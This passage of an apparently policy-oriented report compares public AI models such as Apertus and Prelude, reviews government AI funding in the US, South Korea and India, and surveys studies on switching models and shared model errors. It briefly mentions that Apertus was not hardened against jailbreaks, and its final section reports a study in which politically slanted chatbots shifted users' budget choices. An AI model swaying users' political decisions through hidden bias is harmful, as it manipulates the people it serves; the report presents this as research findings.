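| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus trails both company models on every one of these tests, including the questions about Switzerland that the Swiss team wrote itself.

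A lack of computing power explains little of this. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Apertus used, but the results were very different. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Ibrahim that a truly open developer has to give up some data and that performance suffers. This is probably part of the explanation, but OLMo 2 is also fully open and does better than Apertus on general knowledge and mathematics with less than half as many parameters.

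Hernández-Cano and colleagues point to the later stages of training, where most of the other models had extra reinforcement learning and Apertus did not. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. They also suspect that they adjusted the larger model's weights in steps that were too small during the main run, and say that a tight schedule left no time to experiment with this at full scale. Having no time for such experiments is a disadvantage for a public project that gets one large run at a time.

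Apertus 1.5 performs better than the earlier version. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), gives the 8-billion-parameter model 87% on the instruction test, higher than any other model in the comparison. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the same model's score rises from 51% to 71% when it reasons before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported 89% on those problems for an open-weight model of that size. The larger Apertus model comes within 1.5 points of Llama 3.3 at using outside software tools, but Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024.

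Companies' best models are much further ahead. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds products on Apertus, estimated in Ibrahim's article that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency, has tested Apertus in something close to a real public service. It runs a chatbot that answers questions using the city's website, with one version using Apertus and another using an OpenAI model. Liip's automatic scoring rated 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers to the public as good, up from 40% for version 1.0. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, scored 87%, and the older OpenAI model it replaced scored 70%. When a tester put the same 20 questions to both systems, Luna did better on six, Apertus did better on two, and they tied on 12.

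The trial was small and somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its version of the chatbot used a different search system and received half as much source text. Apertus did not name the mayor, for example, because the search had not found the name. But Liip had cut the source text to save money, since Apertus tokens cost it roughly four times as much as Luna's, and a town council would also have to choose between spending more and supplying less text.

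### How much computing the frontier takes

A standard rule estimates the computing needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with funding from the European Union, released Prelude 9B in December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium trained the model on approximately 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The model has 9.1 billion parameters, so training took about 6 × (9.1 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

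| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.5, smaller | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.5, larger | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | not public | not public | under 10²⁶ |

The token counts for Apertus come from the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. For the first version of the larger Apertus, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is fairly close to the developers' more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

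Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models therefore used at most 14 times as much computing as the larger Apertus, and at most about 180 times as much as Prelude. Prelude used only about 40% more computing than BLOOM had four years earlier.

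A group of governments could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The Apertus team thinks it could repeat its first large run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that speed per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take all 10,752 of Alps's chips about 17 months and cost roughly $260 million at the assumed $2 per chip hour.

That would pay for one successful run, but not for the experiments from which developers learn how to do it well. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, although he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The comparison between Apertus and Llama also suggests that methods matter a great deal. A government that bought 14 times as much machine time and changed nothing else would probably still get a weaker model than Anthropic's. To match frontier models, it would have to pay for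 years of experiments and the people to run them, and no public project has come close.

### What researchers gain from full openness

Apertus has done much better as a research tool. Its team published the code, the training data recipes, and the weights from different stages of training. European law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment, gave the Apertus summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness.

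The developers also published their methods and mistakes. When they trained small models with their own recipe on the same data as OLMo 2, they reached a similar result with 30% to 46% fewer tokens. They report that a less precise number format made training about 26% faster, but the model's errors then jumped and they had to return to an earlier copy. Other laboratories can copy the recipe and avoid the mistake. According to Arrow's theory, companies undersupply this kind of spillover.

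EPFL researchers have already used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical models. SATW's *Compliant by design* argues that the project also benefits students' training, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies.

Openness has not made Apertus fairer. An earlier article by Ibrahim, *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (2025), reports that the model reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. In the developers' own tests, it did slightly worse than Llama and Qwen on a standard measure of social bias. Researchers can at least look for the cause in its training data, which they cannot do with a closed model.

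OpenEuroLLM has been similarly open with Prelude, releasing the model's code, training logs and most of the data. The data from the last phase of training is still to come.

### Languages that companies serve poorly

The first Apertus model was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of that text was not in English. The language count overstates the coverage. An even split of the 6 trillion non-English tokens would give each language about 3 billion, but the large languages have far more and the small ones far less. The developers tested the model in 94 languages.

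Prelude covers a narrower range of languages. Around 80% of its training data is English, code and mathematics, and the other 20% covers more than 30 languages, mostly European. An even split would give each of these languages about 60 billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM says that Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models it evaluated on multilingual tests. On English tests, OpenEuroLLM claims only that Prelude is broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size, which is a lower standard than matching Llama or Qwen.

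Before post-training, the larger Apertus model scored highest of all the models tested on a multilingual measure of everyday reasoning, with 69.8% compared with 68.2% for Qwen 2.5. But Llama and Qwen scored higher on regional knowledge in 44 languages. Apertus seems to handle many languages well but to contain less information about the places where people speak them.

Apertus is most useful for translation. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how the canton of Ticino, where the official language is Italian, built its own translation system on Apertus. The canton's migration office handles personal documents in many languages and needs to keep them private. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article in the Swiss trade press, reports that Apertus has clearly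 improved in Romansh, the smallest of the four. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers says its own translation system helped. A company selling worldwide would have little reason to work on such a small language.

Singapore has taken a cheaper route. Its SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch, but later versions adapt models released by others, including Meta, Google and Alibaba. One version now builds on Apertus. AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. A country that mainly wants better service in its own languages should probably start by adapting an existing model, though it will then depend on others continuing to release good ones. Apertus can be a base for other countries' models even if it never matches the most advanced ones.

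### Who uses these models, and who pays to run them

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and never run it, while a single copy can serve thousands of people. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim that he knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. These include a search tool that journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, use to look through years of debates in the cantonal parliament. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026, because it did not think the model was ready.

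Somebody has to pay for the computing power whenever people use a public model. Ticino pays for its own system, and the Swiss hosting company Infomaniak sells access to Apertus by the token. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service, lets anyone chat with the smaller Apertus 1.5 without logging in. Public AI, which runs the service, lists partners that supply models and computing power, including public supercomputing centres in Australia and Germany as well as Amazon Web Services and Intel. The service therefore depends on the goodwill of its partners, some of which are large American companies.

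A chatbot like Liip's would be expensive to run if it became popular. It adds about 16,000 tokens of source text to each question. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that text costs 1.6 cents per question, or about $5.8 million a year at a million questions a day. Two years of such a service would cost about as much as the main training run of the larger Apertus, which took around 6 million GPU hours, worth $12 million at the assumed rental price. If Apertus also costs four times as much to use as a company's small model, it won't put the downward pressure on the price of routine work that supporters of a public option hope for.

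When nobody pays for hosting, the weights stay online but only people with suitable hardware can use them. The larger Apertus takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its developers give instructions for running it across four data-centre chips. The smaller one fits on a single high-end graphics card. Prelude is not yet ready for public use, even if someone offers to host it, because it only continues text and has no conversational training or safeguards. OpenEuroLLM says a version with further training will follow within weeks.

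Anyone who hosts Apertus for the public has to add filters as well as pay for chips. The Apertus team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. The developers also advise users to download new weights every six months so that requests to delete personal data can take effect.

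A popular host can also supply the user feedback that public developers lack. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, which gave the model's researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use, according to Anchisi (2026) in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*.

### A fallback if companies withdraw

Ticino and Bajour already run Apertus on systems they control. For translation and for searching documents, it is a workable fallback.

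Apertus is weak at more complicated work. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, who otherwise likes the model, told Ibrahim that it is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Apertus 1.5 also cannot use outside tools while its reasoning mode is on, and agents usually need both.

Instead of relying on Apertus as a fallback, a government could keep copies of Llama or Qwen on its own machines. Either would have been more capable than the first Apertus, according to the Apertus developers' own tests, and the government would have had no training costs. However, Meta can revoke its licence for Llama. The stronger argument for Apertus as insurance is that its team could train the next model.

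The team depends partly on companies. It trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, used Alibaba's model to apply the charter, and ranked answers to ordinary questions with a model built on Meta's Llama. These suppliers cannot switch off the existing Apertus, but if the team lost access to their products, it would have to find replacements before it could build another model in the same way.

Public models also stop serving as insurance if they are no longer updated. The training data for the first Apertus ended in spring 2024, well over a year before its release, according to an interview by the Swiss IT company ti&m. In the interview, the project said it planned two releases a year. In its roadmap, it promises Apertus 2.0 in 2027. OpenEuroLLM has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters.

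## Public programmes that fund compute, science and chosen firms

Switzerland's Apertus and Europe's OpenEuroLLM projects each used public funding to build and release a model. Governments also give researchers computing time, pay for science that uses AI, and support companies they hope will build a national model. In these other programmes, whoever does the work usually keeps the results, so what the public gets depends on the terms of the award.

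### Lending computers to researchers

The US National AI Research Resource gives academics access to supercomputers, AI chips, models and datasets. Researchers and teachers in the United States apply with a project, and those who are accepted pay nothing.

In 2020 Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource, and in January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a far smaller pilot in January 2024. Other agencies contributed computing time and companies donated much of the rest, including $30 million of technology from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a longer-term version. That is little more than 1% of what the task force proposed, although the centre is meant to coordinate the computers rather than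 buy them. By the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a bill to make the resource permanent.

NSF still supports the resource. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes an NSF representative who considers it essential to American leadership in AI. But the White House has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027.

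Computing time is a rival good, meaning that one researcher's use leaves less for others, so providing it subsidises the researchers who get it. The public good is what they publish. The companies that donate credits receive no cash, but many young scientists learn to use their products.

### The Genesis Mission and its $5 billion

The Genesis Mission is a larger effort to use AI in science. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories and several of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, describes two tasks that compete for attention. One is to build a shared platform of data, models, computers and automated laboratories. The other is to solve 26 specific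 problems, such as delivering fusion power sooner and cleaning up nuclear sites.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the $5 billion as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies but does not give each agency's share. The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards, so it is unclear how much of the total is new money. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports the sums that individual agencies named at the launch. The Department of Energy offered over $250 million for research awards, and NASA estimated over $100 million across several years. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027. These sums add up to about $1.85 billion, most of it for 2027, for which Congress had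 not yet passed a budget.

Both chambers of Congress refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new Department of Energy office for AI and quantum that would support the Genesis Mission. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), a Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the Department's offices. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

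### What the 297 projects receive

The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July 2026, and after another round in October it counted 297 for the first year. Most received small awards, which the Department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. In that time, a team has to show that AI could transform some piece of research. After six months, officials decide whether the team may go on to a larger, three-year award, and they expect only a small fraction to get one. A few teams skipped the first stage. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 large awards worth $159 million in total, an average of about $13 million. Money for later years depends on Congress.

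Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But companies are the largest group of participants, with 157 of the 342 institutions. The rules encourage companies to take part by requiring large teams to include a company and a national laboratory, while including a university is only "strongly encouraged".

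The Department expects the companies in a project to receive up to 20% of its budget together, and each company must pay at least 20% of its own research costs. In a $750,000 project, companies could therefore receive $150,000 and would have to add at least $37,500. The non-federal share rises to half for demonstrating a product.

On these terms, most of Genesis looks more like research funding than a subsidy to industry. One exception is a large project led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, which will build a detailed computer simulation of SPARC, the company's demonstration reactor. Other fusion researchers may learn from the methods if the company shares them, but the simulation itself is mainly useful to the company.

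### Who owns the results

Ownership varies from project to project. The Department of Energy uses "other transaction" agreements, the flexible contracts that the Defense Department also used to bring in AI companies. *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, explains that these agreements let the Department of Energy claim significant rights over new intellectual property that it might not be able to get through an ordinary grant.

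The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* offers two versions of the patent terms and two of the data terms, and each project takes one of each. One patent option is the standard federal clause, which generally lets the inventor's institution keep the patent and gives the government a free licence to use the invention. The data options are called "Open" and "Proprietary", so two projects with equal awards could differ greatly in what they give the public. Open data is close to a public good, but proprietary data is not, even though taxpayers paid for much of the work.

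The rules also do not guarantee that anyone will be able to download the models. The original call for applications, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), says only that successful models "may be integrated into the American Science Cloud", the shared computing service the Department is building. A scientist with an account could then use a model without being able to copy it. IFP points out that companies already lead in scientific AI models, and suggests that openness is one of the few things that would make another model from Genesis worth building.

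### Whether Genesis takes money from other science

Scientists were worried about their budgets before the first award. In late 2025 the reporter Adrian Cho quoted one observer who said, "We can't abandon the rest of science," and described fears that the Department would carve its new AI office out of the Office of Science, the largest US funder of the physical sciences.

The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026), a newsletter for researchers in one of the affected fields, reports that the Department would redirect about 10% of the office's existing research budgets to Genesis. The cost of running big facilities was already reducing the money available for ordinary grants, and many existing awards were close to expiring. Applicants had six weeks to form a team with partners from other sectors, and each institution could lead only a limited number of proposals.

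The Department disputes the charge. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil "pushed back" on accounts of his office diverting research funds. Officials said in the spring that later awards might return money to researchers.

It is fairly clear that Genesis began with existing money. According to the Department's notice, the first $294 million would come from "prior and current fiscal year funds". IFP found that most of the funding came from regular appropriations, with some from a 2025 law that set aside $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. It is less clear who lost funding as a result. Universities lead most of the projects, so much of the money has gone to the kind of institution that would have received it anyway. But a physicist who used to get a three-year grant for work without AI cannot easily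 replace it with nine months' funding to test an AI method.

The 2027 budget request strengthens the critics' case. It proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13%, according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026). AIP also reports that the office's biological and environmental research would take the deepest cut. Climate and environmental modelling would lose 76% of its funds, and some of the remaining work would shift towards AI and Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, told Liu that the Genesis awards were a good idea but worried that they came alongside the proposed cut to NSF.

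Civilian research has brought substantial benefits in the past, but slowly. The public gains if Genesis adds to that research or speeds it up. If it replaces long-term work with short trials of AI tools, those trials need to produce at least as much as the lost work would have, and it will be years before anyone can measure whether they did.

### Gifts from the vendors

Technology companies have offered much more than Congress has. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also donors. The pledge is about eight times the $294 million that the Department set aside for its research awards.

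The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the companies are giving AI tools and computing credits. A vendor that has already trained its model pays only for inference when a scientist uses it, so a $1 credit may cost the vendor much less than $1. The credits are still useful, because a laboratory that needs a frontier model this year cannot get one from a public source, and donated credits leave more of its grant for people and equipment.

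Many of the companies belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members are expected to contribute computing power, tokens or expertise. In return, IFP says, members benefit from access to the Department's data, expertise and infrastructure. If only members may train on the laboratories' scientific data, they could gain the kind of advantage that Chinese facial-recognition companies got from police video. The consortium had about 70 members by November, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

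Donated credits can also create the dependence that a public programme might have avoided. They work like the low first-year price in the theory of switching costs. When the credits run out, a team has to pay for the same model or repeat its work on another. Suppose a team with a $750,000 grant also uses $250,000 of donated tokens. To continue at full price, it needs a grant a third larger, and a Department that is already short of money has to fund the increase.

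How serious this becomes depends on what the credits pay for. A laboratory that uses donated chips to train its own model still has the weights after the donor leaves. If it spends the credits on querying a closed model, it keeps the answers but not the model. Having several donors also helps if each team can move between them, but a team that has built everything on one donor's systems gains little from having eleven donors.

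Gil's case for the partnerships is mostly practical. "Everybody can contribute, but there's no doubt we're limited," he told Wilkinson. He also said that the plan had always been to involve companies as well as universities and philanthropies, and that the consortium reflects that effort. He still regards Congress as indispensable to what he calls a decade-long endeavour. His argument is a good reason to accept the credits, but it leaves open how the laboratories would manage without them. IFP reasonably holds that the partnerships serve the public if federally funded scientists can use private resources and learn from industry's experts, rather than simply handing over funds, data or expertise.

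### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea pays companies directly to build foundation models and makes them compete to stay in the programme. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, SK Telecom, LG's AI research arm, the games company NC's AI business, and the start-up Upstage. The government budgeted about 530 billion won, or $390 million. It offered the teams advanced chips, training data and help with recruiting researchers, and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to test the teams roughly every six months until two remained.

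The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user opinions. LG's team came first, and NC's team was eliminated because of its scores. Naver's scores were good enough, but the ministry disqualified it because the image-processing component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rules required teams to train their own weights from scratch. Naver replied that it had chosen a proven component for compatibility and had developed the core of the model itself. The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it reopened a place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won in February.

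The contest's rule against borrowed weights, at issue in Naver's case, makes sense only if South Korea wants companies that could build the next model without foreign help. If it mainly wanted good Korean-language service at low cost, it could reuse other developers' work, as Singapore does. This reasoning applies the insurance argument for public models to private firms.

The selected teams promised to publish their models on terms that let other companies use them commercially, and all five released weights from the first round. Those weights are close to a public good, though the licences differ and a team can keep its training data and methods private. The programme also subsidises the winners through computing time, the experience their engineers gain, and the reputation of having won a national contest. A winner can use all three to build later models that it does not publish.

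Testing the teams regularly limits one risk of backing chosen firms, because a company that falls behind loses its support, but it also encourages the teams to train for the tests. The evidence on research grants supports helping small firms like Upstage or Motif more than it supports helping large ones like LG or SK Telecom.

### India's cheaper chips and chosen developers

India combines the American and Korean approaches. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Part of the money covers up to 40% of the bill when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent AI chips from approved providers.

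The mission also selects companies to build Indian models. The first, chosen in April 2025, was Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, which received the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, they would provide about 18 million chip hours, nearly twice what Switzerland gave to Apertus and related models. India then added more developers, whereas South Korea eliminates them. Adding developers reduces the risk of relying on a bad choice, but it also divides a limited supply of chips among more companies and puts less pressure on weak developers.

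The discount on chips favours no particular model, since anyone eligible can use it to train or run any model. It is still a subsidy, which the renters share with the companies that own the chips. The programme also supported one firm, Sarvam, and the public benefit of that support depends on what Sarvam gives back. In March 2026 Sarvam published the weights of two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other Indian developers can now adapt them without having won a place in the programme.

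## Experiments on switching models and on relying on one

South Korea and India pay several companies to build models, which gives public offices more suppliers to choose from. That choice is worth little if changing models is too expensive, or if all the models make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and whether a politically slanted model changes its users' views.

### Moving prompts to a new model

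In a prompt-transfer test, researchers take a prompt that works on one model and give it unchanged to another. The loss from leaving it unchanged is

gap = A(new model, its own best prompt) − A(new model, old prompt)

where A is the share of tasks the model gets right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured this with prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o on five sets of programming problems. Most of them work for the consulting company Accenture. They also built a tool that compares good prompts for the two models on practice tasks, summarises the differences and rewrites the old prompt to match. GPT-4o itself solved an average of 45.1% of the problems.

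| New model | Old prompt unchanged | Prompt rewritten by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 42.6% |

An office that moved from GPT-4o to o3 without changing its prompts would still have gained 18 points, but adapting the prompts would have added about six more. Tuning the prompt directly for o3 gave 69.8%, hardly better than the automatic rewrite. Moving to Llama 3.1 lowered the score by eight points, and the rewriting tool recovered five of them. Some of the drop has nothing to do with prompts, because Llama 3.1 is weaker at programming.

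These models are now old, and tests on other tasks give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% compared with each model's ordinary prompt, and models gave the same answer as before about 90% of the time. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 such swaps on chess puzzles, and performance rose in 31 and fell in 16. One prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%.

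How well a prompt transfers between models seems to depend on the kind of instructions it contains. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about the meaning of a task transfer reliably, while rules about output format need adapting. On 128,000 labelled examples, its automatic translation matched experts' prompts with 97% less manual reworking.

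Staff also have to learn what a new model can do. MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* describes a large experiment in which half the gain from moving to a better model came from the model itself and half from users changing how they wrote their prompts. An agency that judges a rival model in the first week of use may therefore underrate it.

### Moving agents

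Agents should be harder to move between models, because developers build tools, instructions and safety limits around a particular model's weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied agents that repair security flaws in software. One of Google's Gemma models often repeated the same command until it ran out of time. A smaller Gemma model stopped too early, typically after 16 steps. A rule that interrupts repetition helps the first model but does little for the second.

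One set-up lowered the success rate by 12.2 percentage points when used with a model it was not built for. In another case, a weaker model gained 24.5 points from a set-up built for another model, compared with 32.2 from its own. Moving an agent to a new model unchanged can therefore substantially reduce its success rate, but it can also deliver most of the gain available from a set-up built for that model.

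Two other experiments were more encouraging. *HarnessCompass* (2026) took a set-up developed on GPT-5.4 and used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. *MemoHarness* (2026) moved a set-up from GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models, and all six improved, by about ten points on average. Both compared the borrowed set-up with a basic one, so they don't measure how much better a set-up made for the new model would have been. That difference is the loss an agency would care about if it already had a well-tuned agent.

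Rebuilding is getting cheaper. Lbath and colleagues had another AI model read records of failed attempts and redesign the set-up. The redesigning model worked for only 85 minutes, and its changes raised the larger Gemma model's success rate on 200 test problems from 45.5% to 77.7%. If that holds for other kinds of work, the cost of moving an agency's agents to a new model will fall to the cost of testing them.

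An agent may also have to take over half-finished work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through linked tasks such as planning a trip, and gave the new model the old one's records. The new model tended to copy the old one's habits. A strong model that inherited a weak model's records checked its work less often and did worse than when it did the whole job itself. For one pair of models, summarising the records before the handover raised the average score from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below the strong model's score when it worked alone. Summarising made results worse when a weak model took over from a strong one, because it removed good examples.

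Such handovers may be easier between models from the same vendor. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched models in the middle of conversations. The score changed significantly in 22% of the switches on one test and 25% on the other, sometimes for the better. On the test that involved answering questions about a text, switching between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. IBM had the same advantage with customers whose old machines were compatible with its new ones.

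### What developers do when a model disappears

Customers could switch vendors when a model is retired. In the observational study *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public software projects for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among changes that named the new model, only 8% moved to another company, and another 16% added a second supplier. Developers were no more likely to leave their vendor if the retirement had broken their software.

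The typical change added six lines of code to programs that only sent prompts, 63 to agents, 155 to programs that searched a collection of documents, and 693 to programs built on a model the developer had fine-tuned. Switching models is therefore much more work for an agency that has a vendor fine-tune a model on its own files than for one that writes prompts.

These developers rarely switched vendors, and the edits were small, which suggests that most stay for reasons other than the effort of rewriting code. They may like their vendor's models or want to avoid the work of comparing alternatives. Developers mentioned tests of the new model's answers in fewer than 5% of the changes. A public office that decides benefit claims could not responsibly switch models without such tests.

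The code that models write could also make it harder to switch providers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examines whether coding models favour their own maker's services, since an early choice of one company's cloud tools can carry through the rest of a program. It cites research showing that models sometimes favour particular tools over equally good alternatives.

### One system, the same refusals

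If many offices use one model, a person it misjudges may have nowhere else to go. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three offices, and each office's system wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the offices make independent mistakes, about 271 people are wrongly refused at least once, but only one is refused by all three. If all three offices use the same system on the same information, it refuses the same 100 people three times. The total number of wrong refusals is 300 either way, but the shared system concentrates them on fewer people, who are refused everywhere they apply.

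Kleinberg and Raghavan are concerned with the quality of hiring. In their model, firms take turns to hire, and each ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that one vendor sells to every firm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's staff, the firms may collectively hire weaker people than if each had used its own judgement. Separate rankings give a good candidate whom one firm undervalues another chance to be noticed.

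Later theoretical work has found less harm in some settings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that it does not seem severe. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can avoid much of the loss if they don't all pursue the top-ranked candidates. These results concern employers competing for staff. A tax or benefits office does not compete for applicants, so it lacks this reason to reconsider someone the model ranked low.

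### Whether different vendors make different mistakes

The obvious remedy is to give offices different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared every pair among 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

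Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the best model from each vendor may therefore add less variety than the number of vendors suggests. Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard, in which an agency asks two models the same question and sends the case to a person only if they disagree. At the average rate of agreement in the first test, the agency would miss 60% of the cases in which both models are wrong.

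Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. Each employer ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With one shared model, every employer interviewed the same quarter, so 75% of applicants got no interview, however many employers there were. Having 20 employers use 20 different models reduced this to about 20%, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure may overstate the harm.

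In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person, and less variety in models sometimes led to better results. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. Accuracy can also outweigh variety, since employers hired the best-qualified people when they used the newest model from each company, although those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did.

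Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), some of whom had raised the alarm, also challenge the 60% figure in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They point out that models may fail together because some questions are hard. When they reanalysed the same two sets of questions with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, most of the unexplained agreement shrank or vanished. But the method learns which questions are hard from the models' failures, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will classify the affected questions as hard and find nothing unusual. Jo and colleagues cannot yet tell whether the agreement comes from hard questions or shared blind spots.

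Two models may wrongly reject the same person's claim because they share a blind spot or because the question is hard for everyone. The cause makes no difference to that person, since the second model did not catch the first one's error either way. It does matter when choosing a safeguard, because a human reviewer may catch a blind spot that models share but is less likely to help with a question that is hard for everyone.

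Running several copies of one model adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on forecasting questions. The number of independent opinions that n correlated forecasters are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.68, the result is 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

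### How far a slanted model moves its users

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans online. They randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and told nobody that the model might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model, and then made a final decision. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned against their own party.

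| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

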